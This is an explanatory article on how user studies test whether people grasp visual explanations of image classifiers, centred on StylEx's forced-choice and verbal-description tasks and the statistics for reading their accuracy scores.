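# Testing whether people grasp a visual explanation: forced-choice and verbal-description studies

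## What are these studies meant to find out?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as cat or dog, or healthy leaf or sick leaf. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision just by reading the millions of numbers inside it. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a classifier from the outside. Some explain with pictures. They change one feature of a photograph, such as the size of a cat's pupils, and show how the classifier's output changes with it.

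Such a picture explains something only if the viewer can tell what has changed. Researchers test this by asking people either to pick the animation that shows the same change as an example (a forced-choice task) or to describe the change in a few words (a verbal description task). A group at Google used both tasks in 2021 to test StylEx, its own explanation method, and two other groups set out to replicate the work in 2022.

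### What a heatmap leaves out

For each picture, a classifier computes one score per category and outputs the category with the highest score. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) gives a workable definition of dependence, in which the answer depends on a part of the picture if removing that part lowers the score for the predicted category. The answer itself need not change, since a classifier might lose much of its score for "cat" when the whiskers are removed and still output "cat".

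People want to know what a classifier relies on because it can be highly accurate for the wrong reasons. In a well-known demonstration, a network distinguished huskies from wolves mostly by whether the background was snow or grass. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) rebuilt that case to test heatmaps, the usual tool for finding such faults. To make a heatmap, an algorithm estimates how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's score and lays a colour-coded map of the estimates over the photograph. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists heatmaps as the most common explanations that mark regions of an image.

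A heatmap is a good way to catch a classifier that depends on snow, but it is much less useful when the marked region is an ear. The viewer then knows that the ear matters, but not whether it matters because it is pointed, because it is narrow at the base, or for some other reason. Lang and Mosseri (2022) raise the same problem as a question about colour and shape in *Introducing StylEx*, a blog post by two of the method's developers. In *Explaining in Style*, the paper that introduced StylEx, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) point out that some features, such as size, have no particular place in the picture, so a heatmap has no good way to display them.

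Colin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants studied pictures together with the classifier's answers, and some also saw heatmaps. Everyone then predicted the classifier's answers on new pictures without heatmaps. On huskies and wolves, people who had practised with the most helpful type of heatmap ended at 84% correct, compared with 63% for people who had practised without heatmaps. On photographs of two fox species that the classifier often confused, none of the six types of heatmap helped.

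The researchers' explanation is that the marked regions of the two kinds of fox look too much alike, so knowing where to look helps little. Their evidence is a correlation across three sets of images, which is only suggestive. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the same researchers, treats the missing "what" as one of two hypotheses. The other is that the classifiers' strategies are too unlike human ones.

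### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different in the picture for the output to change. In the form that Lang and colleagues use, if the input had been x̃ instead of x, the output would have been ỹ instead of y, and a person can easily say how x̃ differs from x. In their example, a classifier labels a picture as a cat, and the explanation is that the probability of "cat" would fall by 10% if the pupils were larger. The altered picture x̃ is called the counterfactual image.

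*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026), which uses a newer kind of image generator, requires an explanation to show the smallest change that flips the prediction, whereas a single StylEx animation only has to shift the classifier's output.

To understand a classifier's output, a viewer needs an altered picture in which one attribute, a single visual feature such as pupil size or an open mouth, changes while the rest stays the same. Most altered pictures make poor explanations. Replacing a cat picture with a photograph of a random dog changes the output, but the two pictures differ in every respect, so the viewer cannot tell which difference mattered. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer, but the alterations usually mean nothing to a person. Other methods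 morph a cat gradually into a dog, but then eyes, ears and mouth all change together.

### How StylEx makes its animations

StylEx gets this kind of control from StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates realistic pictures. To produce a picture, StyleGAN2 computes a long row of numbers called style coordinates. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) counted 9,088 of them in a version that produces images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, and found that changing one coordinate often changes one attribute and little else. In portraits, separate coordinates controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it had and whether it wore an earring. There were exceptions. Of the ten coordinates most closely tied to each region of the picture, the researchers subjectively judged that between four and ten controlled something meaningful.

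An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns from photographs alone, so its coordinates may miss details that a particular classifier depends on. In StylEx, Lang and colleagues therefore include the classifier when training the generator. Without it, the generator produced only healthy-looking retinas, which are useless for explaining a classifier that detects eye disease. An encoder network compresses a photograph into a code, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from that code and the classifier's output. Training penalises visible differences between the original and rebuilt pictures, and any difference between the classifier's outputs on the two. A search procedure, AttFind, then shifts every style coordinate up and down on many photographs. For a photograph x, its altered version x̃ and a category y, it computes the change in score, C_y(x̃) − C_y(x), and averages this over the photographs. It keeps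 the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the photographs on which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. For each coordinate it keeps, StylEx produces animations that flicker between the original and the altered picture.

AttFind's search returns the index of a coordinate and a direction, up or down. It doesn't name the coordinate or check whether people can see what changes. Names such as "glasses" come from whoever watches the animations. A coordinate could have a large effect on the score while people see only a vague shimmer, or something different in every picture, and the search would still rank it highly.

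### Three criteria, two tasks

Lang and colleagues propose three criteria for such explanations. One is visual coherence, which means that people can identify the attribute a coordinate controls. A coordinate that controls pupil dilation in cats meets this criterion because people understand it after a few examples. A coordinate that dilates the pupils in some images and shortens the ears in others does not, even if the change in each image is obvious. Judging coherence therefore requires looking at the whole series of images rather than one animation.

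Distinctness means that people can tell the attributes apart. If two coordinates both widen the pupils, each might be coherent, but the second would add nothing. The remaining criterion is the effect on the classifier. Changing an attribute should change the output, and changing several together should flip the prediction on most images. The researchers tested this without participants, by computing the share of images whose predicted class flips when they change at most ten attributes. They call this test sufficiency.

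An explanation can do well on the first two criteria and badly on the last. For comparison, the Google group selected coordinates from an ordinary StyleGAN2 using Wu and colleagues' method, which was not proposed as a way to explain classifiers. On pictures of leaves, these attributes barely affected the classifier, but participants recognised them about as well as those of StylEx.

In the forced-choice task, a participant sees four animations. The two on the left show the same attribute. One of the two on the right also shows that attribute, and the other shows a different one. The participant has to pick the animation on the right that matches the pair on the left. Lang and colleagues take a correct answer as evidence of coherence, because the participant had only two examples to go by, and of distinctness, because the participant told the attribute apart from another one.

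In the verbal description task, a different set of participants watches four animations of a single style coordinate. Each participant writes one to four words to describe the most prominent change. If most of them choose the same word, this is evidence of coherence, and if the most common word differs from one attribute to the next, this is evidence of distinctness.

Task names vary between papers. One of the replications, by van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, calls the forced-choice task the "classification study", which can mislead because people, not the network, do the classifying.

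### Seeing the change and knowing the classifier

Both tasks test whether people can see and name the change, but not whether they then know how the classifier behaves. For example, a participant might watch an animation for an age classifier and correctly write "glasses". The participant does not have to say whether glasses raise or lower the probability of "old", how strongly they do so compared with white hair, or what the classifier would output for a teenager in glasses.

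Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* about earlier studies in which participants had to notice that "smiling" changed across a series of images, or sort images under a concept. In their view, these tasks check only whether an explanation is accessible and "cannot measure any insights the users gained about the model". They do not discuss StylEx, but its two tasks are of the same type. In their own study, 240 participants had to judge which attributes were relevant to the classifier's decisions, a question nobody can answer by describing the picture.

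Colin and colleagues define a person's understanding of a classifier as how well the person can predict its answers on new images. Researchers call a test of this ability forward simulation.

The narrower question is still worth asking despite this objection, because this kind of explanation can work only if people recognize what changes. Someone who cannot see that the pupils change is unlikely to learn from the animation that pupils matter. Lang and colleagues also did not rely on the user study alone, since they ran the sufficiency test too. But the user study connects people with attributes, and the sufficiency test connects attributes with the classifier. Whether people understand the classifier, which is presumably why anyone wants an explanation, has to be inferred.

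A person who could predict every output would have learned about the classifier, but not necessarily about cats or ageing. Lang and Mosseri say explicitly that StylEx explains a classifier, not reality. If many of the older people in the training photographs happened to wear glasses, an animation may accurately show that glasses affect the classifier's output, even if that effect has little to do with age. The developers consider this an advantage because it can expose a bias in the data.

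### Where the tasks stand among evaluations

Researchers usually sort such studies using the three types of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Application-grounded evaluation has people do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the help of the explanation. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, often without special expertise, but gives them a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and relies on a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of an explanation.

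Both StylEx tasks are human-grounded, and the sufficiency test is functionally grounded. An application-grounded test might have given eye specialists the animations for the retina classifier and counted how many of its errors they caught. The StylEx paper reports no such test. Its forced-choice results cover faces, leaves, and cats and dogs. The verbal task covered only faces and cats and dogs, which the researchers chose because laypeople know them well.

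The term "forced choice" can cause confusion here. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's list of human-grounded experiments, "binary forced choice" means that people see two explanations and choose the better one. That is a judgement of quality with no correct answer, whereas the StylEx task has one correct option. Their list also includes forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and an output and say what would have to change for the classifier to give a different output. The StylEx animations seem well suited to this test, but neither of the two tasks uses it.

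Any test with people is unusual in explainable AI research. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched the literature with a librarian's help and found 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which 128, or 0.7%, had run some form of human study. Their keyword search will have missed studies that used other terms, but hardly enough to make such studies common.

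Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a study's claim should match its type of evaluation. Lang and colleagues claim "explanations understood by human users". The two tasks are the right kind of test if this means that people recognise the attribute and can tell it from others. But if it means that people understand the classifier, the claim needs a test where they predict what the classifier will do.

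## How does the forced-choice task work?

Lang and colleagues ran the forced-choice task on Amazon Mechanical Turk for four classifiers, which predicted the perceived gender of a face, the perceived age of a face, whether a leaf was healthy or sick, and whether an animal was a cat or a dog. In the instructions, which appear in the supplement to *Explaining in Style*, they describe the pair on the left as "examples of the same transformation" and ask which candidate on the right, A or B, shows a similar one. They do not name the transformation or mention a classifier.

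### One trial

Among the coordinates that AttFind ranked highest for the age classifier, the researchers labelled one "Add/Remove Glasses" and another "Eyebrow Thickness". This example uses the paper's notation, with glasses as attribute i and eyebrow thickness as attribute j.

On the left, two faces flicker between their original and altered versions, and glasses appear and disappear on both. On the right, candidate A's eyebrows thicken and thin, while candidate B's glasses appear and disappear. The participant should pick B. Candidate A is the distractor, or wrong option.

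The participant has to work out from two example animations what the change is. One animation might not be enough, because other things can change along with the glasses, such as the shading around the eyes. The second animation lets the participant ignore changes that appear on only one face. The participant then has to recognise the shared change on a new face.

If the coordinate added glasses to one face and opened the mouth of the other, the two left-hand animations would have nothing in common, and the participant would have to guess. The participant would also have to guess if the coordinate and attribute j both added glasses, because both candidates would then match the pair on the left. People can therefore get most trials right only if the attributes are coherent and distinct. A low score is harder to interpret because either problem could have caused it.

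The choice of distractor also affects how hard the task is. Glasses and eyebrows are probably a fairly hard pair because both changes happen in the same part of the face, so someone who noticed only that something moves near the eyes could not choose between them. If j were white hair, another of the age attributes, that vague impression would be enough. A participant can also answer by elimination, seeing that thicker eyebrows do not fit the pair on the left without being sure what does.

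An answer is correct if the participant picks the animation that comes from the same style coordinate as the pair on the left. The researchers' label for that coordinate, "glasses", doesn't affect the score. A participant who thinks the coordinate makes people look studious will still get full marks, as long as the glasses give that impression every time.

### What participants scored

For each classifier, the researchers used the top six coordinates from StylEx and, for comparison, the top six that Wu and colleagues' method selects from an ordinary StyleGAN2. The table shows the fraction of correct answers; guessing would give about 0.5.

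| Classifier | StylEx | Wu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.96 (± 0.047) | 0.783 (± 0.186) |
| Perceived age | 0.983 (± 0.037) | 0.85 (± 0.095) |
| Healthy / sick leaves | 0.916 (± 0.068) | 0.91 (± 0.081) |
| Cats / dogs | 0.933 (± 0.05) | 0.65 (± 0.18) |

StylEx scored above 0.9 for all four classifiers. It led by 28 percentage points on cats and dogs, 18 on gender and 13 on age, but by less than one point on leaves.

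The baseline differs from StylEx in two ways. Its generator was trained without the classifier, and it selects coordinates whose values differ between the two labels, such as cat and dog, instead of using AttFind. In the sufficiency test, Lang and colleagues also tried an intermediate version that applied AttFind to an ordinary generator, but they report no forced-choice results for it. The table therefore doesn't show whether people recognised the StylEx attributes more easily because of how the generator was trained or because of how AttFind chose the coordinates.

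Neither the paper nor the supplement gives the number of participants, the number of trials or the pairs of attributes that participants saw. Six attributes make 15 possible pairs, or 30 if it matters which attribute is i. The supplement does show four sample questions from the gender survey. Ten people answered each of them, and 10, 10, 9 and 10 of them were right. (One replication of 2022, published like the other under the title *[Re] Explaining in Style*, had 54 participants.)

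We can guess the remaining details from the figures in the table. Suppose each survey had six questions, one per attribute, and ten people answered each question. If everyone was right on five questions and nine people were right on the sixth, the average would be 0.983 and the standard deviation across questions 0.037, which is exactly the StylEx entry for age. Four questions with ten correct answers and two with nine would give 0.967 and 0.047, which matches the entry for gender if the researchers cut off the last digit of the average. Most of the other entries also fit this pattern, though the ± value for the baseline on leaves does not. If the guess is right, each average comes from only 60 answers, and participants saw at most six of the 15 attribute pairs for each classifier, so most pairs were never tested for distinctness.

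### Finding the intruder

Tests of this kind are older than StylEx and were used on text before pictures. A topic model is a program that sorts the vocabulary of a collection of documents into topics, each a list of words with probabilities. Like style coordinates, the topics come without names, and users typically assumed they meant something.

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) tested this assumption with a task called word intrusion. Mayhew (2013) lists the steps in a class presentation on the paper. The researcher picks a topic at random, takes its five most probable words, and adds a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. A participant then sees the six words in shuffled order and has to find the one that does not belong. Among "bread", "flour", "oven", "dough" and "yeast", "senator" stands out. If the five words had little in common,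 the participant would have no reason to single out the sixth.

The intruder has to be probable in another topic because participants might otherwise pick it out just because it is rare. The StylEx task has a similar safeguard. Its distractor is also one of the top six attributes, so both candidates should show a real change, and participants can't simply reject the one that barely changes.

Chang and colleagues used the task on Mechanical Turk to compare three kinds of topic model. At the time, researchers often judged such models by how well they predicted text outside their training data. Surprisingly, models that did better on this measure could have less meaningful topics. This is a strong argument for asking people instead of relying only on an automatic measure, and it applies equally to AttFind's ranking.

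*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) used an intruder test on pictures. Its method, ACE, takes photographs of one category, such as police vans, and cuts them into segments at three levels of detail. It then groups segments that produce similar activity inside the network, and treats each group as a "concept", such as tyres or the police logo. Thirty participants saw six images at a time and had to find the one that was conceptually different. After four practice questions, they answered 15 questions about ACE's concepts and 15 about concepts that people had labelled by hand. They were right on 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the hand-labelled ones, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

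These scores favour ACE, but they are so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have distinguished a good method from an excellent one. The intruders may have been too easy to spot. A patch of asphalt among five tyres differs from them in colour, texture and shape, so a person can pick it out without knowing what the tyres have in common. The StylEx test may have the same problem when the two attributes in a trial are very different.

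Ghorbani and colleagues also ran a two-option test, closer to the StylEx task. One option showed four segments from the same concept, and the other showed four random segments from photographs of the same category. Thirty participants judged which option was more meaningful, and they chose the real concept 95.6% of the time. This is evidence that the concepts are coherent, but not that they are distinct from each other, because the alternative was a random set of segments rather than another concept.

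Researchers still use the intruder test. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants saw four text examples with highlighted passages and had to find the one that did not share a concept with the others. The researchers recruited 42 people on Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and had three of them answer each question. To test whether people could predict the model's output, they ran a separate forward simulation experiment with 24 participants.

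### Choosing among fifteen shapes

Lang and colleagues say their setup is similar to one by Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) in *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, which they cite in a later version, but the two setups are less similar than this suggests.

Yeh and colleagues wanted a test in which they knew the right answer, so they made their own pictures. Each picture contained up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and positions, and its labels depended on only five of them. A network learned to predict the labels with 99.9% accuracy. The researchers then used several methods to extract five concepts from the network. For each concept, a participant saw the ten image patches that matched it most closely, and picked the most common and coherent shape from a list of all 15.

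The 20 participants were graduate students who knew something about machine learning. Each judged the concepts from two randomly chosen methods, so eight people judged each method. An answer of shapes 1, 2, 5, 7 and 5 counted as three correct concepts, because only shapes 1 to 5 affected the labels and a repeated shape counted once.

With the researchers' own method, every participant found all five shapes. Participants found an average of 3.875 with principal component analysis and 3.75 with k-means clustering, both standard statistical techniques, and 2.75 with a variant of ACE. The researchers also counted how many of a participant's five answers matched the most common answer to the same question. On this measure, the other three methods scored between 4.375 and 4.75 out of five.

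People mostly agreed about what they saw in the patches, even when the methods had failed to find the right shapes. Yeh and colleagues explain that the weaker methods often found the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept, or found shapes unrelated to the labels. Measuring only agreement would have missed most of the difference between the methods.

In the StylEx task, as in Yeh and colleagues' study, participants infer a common feature from examples and then choose from a fixed set of options. StylEx uses two examples instead of ten and two options instead of 15, and it has no independent answer key. In Yeh and colleagues' study, a correct answer meant that the participant had found a shape that determined the labels, so the score also reflected whether the explanation was true. Nobody has such a key for an age classifier trained on photographs, so the StylEx scores don't reflect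 whether the explanation is true.

### Testing single units

The task most similar to the StylEx task may come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception, usually with many short trials. Researchers in this tradition study a single unit of a classifier rather than the whole classifier. A unit computes one number from a picture, called its activation, and the researchers test whether people can learn from examples what makes that number high.

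*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 2021 study by Borowski and colleagues. The participant sees pictures that activate a unit very strongly and pictures that activate it very weakly, then picks which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. Borowski and colleagues used the task to compare ordinary photographs with feature visualisations, which are artificial pictures that an algorithm optimises to activate a unit as strongly as possible. They found that photographs explained the units better than the best feature visualisations did.

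In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues extended the method to nine vision models, testing 80 units from each, and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. Participants were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50, which has an older design, and 80% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer like most current vision models.

The layout is much like that of a StylEx trial, but the participant solves a different problem. Two photographs differ in many ways, so the participant has to work out what the strongly activating ones have in common. A StylEx animation largely isolates the relevant change by showing the same face with and without it. The correct answer in the unit task also depends on how the unit responds to a new photograph. The participant is in effect predicting the behaviour of a small part of the network, so the task is closer to forward simulation than the StylEx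 task is.

Colin and colleagues exposed a weakness in the unit task with a control experiment. They replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which contain little or no information about what the unit responds to. People should then have been right about half the time. For ResNet-50, 62 participants were right on 60.0% of 2,480 trials, and for ViT-B/32, 46 participants were right on 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both results were too far above 50% to be plausibly due to luck.

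According to the researchers, participants could answer by elimination. They could still see the weakly activating pictures, which showed what the unit does not respond to. If these pictures show a lot of corn and one of the two new pictures also shows corn, the other is the better guess, even for someone who doesn't know what the unit does respond to.

The size of this advantage differs between networks, so ranking them by it can give a different order than ranking them by raw score. In Zimmermann and colleagues' study, ResNet-50 had a higher raw score than the transformer ViT-B/32, but it scored only 23 points above its own control result, while ViT-B/32 scored about 26 points above its own.

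StylEx participants saw no examples of what attribute i does not do, so they could not use this shortcut. They could still reject a candidate that looked wrong. Lang and colleagues report no control with uninformative animations on the left, though one would be easy to build. If people still picked the "right" candidate more than half the time after seeing two unrelated animations, something other than recognizing the attribute would be helping them.

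### Newer models, without the forced choice

Colin and colleagues dropped the forced-choice format for their main experiment. They tested six vision transformers. Four were foundation models, which are trained on large amounts of data so that they can be adapted to many tasks. The other two were trained in the traditional way, on labelled pictures.

They also stopped testing single units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things, and tested features from a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that translates the activity of many units into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing. The list had 7,680 features for five of the models and 3,840 for the smallest. The researchers tested between 500 and 1,300 features per model, chosen because they mattered to the model's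 predictions on a fixed set of 559 pictures.

Participants studied a feature through nine photographs that activated it strongly, heatmaps that marked where it was active, and one artificial picture. They then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to appear. Their score depended on how active the feature was at that spot, with 50 being the score expected by chance. There was no wrong picture to rule out, so participants could not use elimination in the same way as in a forced-choice task.

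The traditionally trained transformer of the same size as the foundation models scored highest, at 86. The foundation models CLIP and DINOv3 scored just under 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 scored about 71. The scores depend on heatmaps, which only estimate where a feature is active, but the broad order of the models stayed the same when the researchers rescored the clicks with a different kind of heatmap.

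Clicking would suit StylEx less well, because it works for features with a definite place in the picture. The first attribute StylEx lists for the age classifier is skin pigmentation, which covers the whole face. Even for an attribute with a clear location, such as the eyebrows, a click would not show whether the participant had noticed the eyebrows becoming thicker, darker or higher. To address this part of the problem, Colin and colleagues ran a second test in which participants described the feature in their own words.

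## What does an accuracy score show?

StylEx scored 0.96 for the gender classifier, so 96 of every 100 answers were correct. The score does not show that people recognised 96% of the attributes, or that 96% of the participants recognised all of them. To interpret it, a reader also needs to know how many answers would be correct by guessing, and which attributes and pictures people made mistakes on.

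### Correcting for guesses

Someone who picks one of two animations at random is right half the time, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.5 to 1. A correction for guessing rescales this range to run from 0 to 1. If participants know the answer in a share k of the trials and guess in the rest, the share of correct answers is p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1. On cats and dogs, the correction turns the baseline's 0.65 into 0.30 and StylEx's 0.933 into 0.866.

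The formula comes from school and university exams. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) gives the general version, R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and C the number of options per question. With two options this is R − W, and dividing by the number of questions gives 2p − 1.

Frary considers "correction for guessing" a bad name, because the corrected score isn't the score people would have got without guessing. The formula assumes that people either know the answer or choose at random among all the options, but people often have partial knowledge. In one of Frary's examples, someone knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option in each. This person can expect five right answers and ten wrong ones, so the formula awards 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points, even though they knew none of the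 answers. Partial knowledge helps even more with two options, because ruling out one identifies the other as correct.

In perception research, the know-or-guess assumption is part of high-threshold models. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015) write in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* that decades of experiments favour signal detection theory instead. In this theory, a stimulus produces an internal response that can have any strength, and random noise makes it stronger or weaker from trial to trial. The theory has no threshold below which people perceive nothing and above which they are always right.

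The baseline's score of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that people understood 30% of the trials, because they may have had a faint impression in every trial that was right 65% of the time. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of how clutter interferes with recognising objects, uses the same kind of correction for convenience, but says that the usual justification for the correction doesn't make sense for tasks where people identify what they see.

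The correction also adds no evidence, because it doubles both the gap between the two methods on cats and dogs, from 0.283 to 0.566, and the uncertainty in that gap.

Even the chance level of 0.5 depends on where the correct answers are. According to *Visual processing*, a study of conscious perception, response bias can distort the proportion of correct answers. A person with this bias tends towards one answer when the evidence is weak. In the four sample questions in the supplement to *Explaining in Style*, the correct answers were B, B, A and B, so a participant who always clicked B would have been right three times out of four. Random placement of four answers would produce a three-to-one split half the time, but in a short survey it is safer to put the correct answer on each side equally often.

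### One failure in a good average

The average score can be high even if two of the six attributes are duplicates. Suppose participants are always right on 14 of the 15 possible pairs but guess on the last because they cannot tell its two attributes apart. The average is then (14 + 0.5)/15 = 0.967, which is higher than StylEx's score for the gender classifier.

An incoherent attribute does more damage. Suppose the survey asks one question about each of six attributes, and one attribute changes something different in every photograph. If people are right on the other five and guess on this one, getting it right half the time, the average is 5.5/6 = 0.917. StylEx scored 0.916 on leaves, but many other patterns of mistakes produce the same average, so the score doesn't show that one of its leaf attributes was incoherent.

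The pattern of wrong answers can often show whether coherence or distinctness failed, though a single wrong answer cannot. Suppose a table has a row for each attribute that participants have to match and a column for each distractor. If the glasses attribute is incoherent, scores will be low across the whole glasses row. If glasses and eyebrow thickness look too much alike, only the two cells that pair them will be low. Filling in the table for six attributes takes 30 questions. Lang and colleagues report only the average for each set of six, so readers cannot do this check with the published figures.

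Scores far below chance are informative too. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, suggest using them in hearing tests to detect deliberate wrong answers or faulty equipment. In the StylEx task, if only one person in ten picked the "correct" animation, the other nine must have seen something that led them to the distractor. Perhaps both animations on the left also darkened the background, and the distractor did so more obviously than the correct candidate.

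### Distractors and moving regions

Researchers can make the same attributes look more or less recognisable by choosing different distractors (wrong options). *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025) describes a method for writing distractors for fill-in-the-gap questions. When English learners took a test with these distractors, they chose the ones labelled "hard" more often than those labelled "easy".

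*VASR* (2022), a collection of picture puzzles, includes wrong answers chosen to block particular shortcuts. Each puzzle shows a change from one picture to another and asks which of four candidates shows the same change to a third picture. If the change introduces a monkey, one wrong candidate shows a monkey in the wrong situation, while others show a similar situation without a monkey. People who look only for the monkey, or only for the situation, can therefore choose the wrong picture.

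An obvious shortcut in the StylEx task is to match the region that changes without working out what changes there. The researchers' labels allow a rough estimate of the score this would produce. The top six attributes for the age classifier are skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, dark or white hair, the thickness and position of the lips, and bangs. Someone who can only tell whether the change affects the whole face, the eyes, the mouth or the hair would confuse eyebrows with glasses and hair colour with bangs, but would easily distinguish the other 13 pairs. If they guessed on the two hard pairs, their expected score would be (13 + 1)/15 = 0.933.

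For the gender classifier, the top six attributes are stubble, moustache, lipstick, eyebrow thickness, nose width and eye makeup. Three of these are around the mouth and two around the eyes, so there are four hard pairs, and someone who noticed only the region would be expected to score (11 + 2)/15 = 0.867. Participants in the StylEx study scored 0.983 for age and 0.96 for gender. If all the pairs appeared equally often, participants probably noticed more than the region. But if most of the distractors changed a distant part of the face, matching regions could explain nearly all of the correct answers.

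A harder test would use a moustache as the distractor for lipstick. The supplement lists an even better pair for the gender classifier, "Eyebrow Thickness" and "Raise Eyebrows", but "Raise Eyebrows" is eighth on the list, so it was not among the six attributes studied.

The score also depends on which examples people see. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people looked for the intruder among text examples for 56 features of a sparse autoencoder. They were right 65% of the time on average, but 78% of the time when the examples activated the feature most strongly. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), participants in the unit task scored much lower when they saw photographs with less extreme activations instead of those that activated each unit most and least strongly.

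For the figures in their paper, Lang and colleagues picked photographs on which the attribute had a significant effect, but they do not report how they picked the photographs for the user study. If they used the same rule, the scores apply to clear examples of each attribute, and people might do worse on ordinary photographs.

### The tie on leaves

StylEx scored 0.916 on leaves and the baseline scored 0.91, a difference of six answers in a thousand. A study would need about 35,000 independent answers for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size with an ordinary significance test. The result is therefore no evidence that StylEx is better on leaves, and weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

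One possible reason for the tie is a ceiling effect, which occurs when a task is so easy that good and very good methods both score near the maximum. In practice, that maximum may be below 1. If one in ten online workers clicks at random and everyone else is always right, the score will be 0.95, however clear the animations are. For leaves, the researchers labelled StylEx's leading attributes as leaf colour, a rotten tip, spots, and blight on the lower part of the leaf, which should be easy to tell apart. The baseline's attributes may have been just as easy.

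It is also possible that the two methods do produce equally recognisable changes in leaves. Lang and colleagues don't dispute this, but they point to the sufficiency test, where StylEx flipped the prediction on 91.2% of the leaf images and the baseline flipped it on 14.6%.

A harder forced-choice task could distinguish between the two possible reasons for the tie. If both methods still scored the same when the distractor changed the same part of the leaf, a ceiling effect would be less likely.

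### Testing a score against chance

When people guess between two options, the share of correct answers varies around half. If ten people guess on the same question, there is about a 17% chance that seven or more will be right. With n guesses, the binomial distribution gives the probability of exactly r correct answers as C(n, r)/2ⁿ, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r answers out of n. Steffens and colleagues criticize most publications on forced-choice hearing tests for treating the chance level as a fixed number.

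Suppose 20 people each answer the same two-option question once, and 15 are right. If everyone were guessing, there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Exactly 15 people are right in 15,504 of them, which gives a probability of 0.0148. A binomial test also counts the better results, from 16 to 20 correct, which raises the probability to 0.021. If all 20 people were guessing, a score of 15 or more would therefore occur in about one study in 48. Most researchers would conclude that at least some of them were not guessing.

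That is a modest conclusion, because the test doesn't show how well people recognised the attribute. For that, a confidence interval is more useful. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. One good method for proportions, the Wilson interval, uses

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For the invented data, p is 0.75 and n is 20, which gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. After the guessing correction, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.78, so the attribute might be barely recognisable or fairly clear.

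The same method works for the four sample questions that Lang and colleagues published. Ten correct answers out of ten give an interval from 0.72 to 1, and nine out of ten give one from 0.60 to 0.98. Both results are clearly better than guessing, but ten people are too few to show that nearly everyone would recognise the attribute.

Accuracy can be above chance even when attributes are not easy to recognise. If the baseline's 0.65 on cats and dogs came from 60 independent answers, guessing would produce a score at least that high only about once in 70 studies, yet 35% of the answers were wrong.

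### What the ± might mean

The main text of *Explaining in Style* gives a ± value with every score but doesn't define it. It could be a standard deviation, which measures how much individual values differ from their average. It could be a standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary across repeats of the study. Or it could be half the width of a confidence interval. These three readings lead to quite different conclusions about the baseline's score on cats and dogs, 0.65 (± 0.18).

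| If ± 0.18 is | What follows |
|---|---|
| the standard deviation across six attributes | People recognised some attributes much better than others; the standard error is about 0.07 |
| a standard error | A rough 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 1 and includes both guessing and the StylEx score of 0.933 |
| half the width of a 95% interval | The interval runs from 0.47 to 0.83 and includes guessing, but not 0.933 |

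The standard deviation seems most likely. For the age classifier, 0.983 plus 0.037 is 1.02, and a proportion can't exceed 1, so a carefully made confidence interval would not have extended that far. In one of the replications, Van de Geijn and colleagues also read the values as standard deviations when they compared their results with the originals. The standard deviation across six questions reproduces most of the printed values.

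If the ± values are standard deviations across attributes, they help show whether the mistakes came from a single attribute. On leaves, five perfect attributes and one at chance would average 0.917, with a standard deviation of 0.186. The printed ± value is 0.068, so the mistakes must have been spread more evenly.

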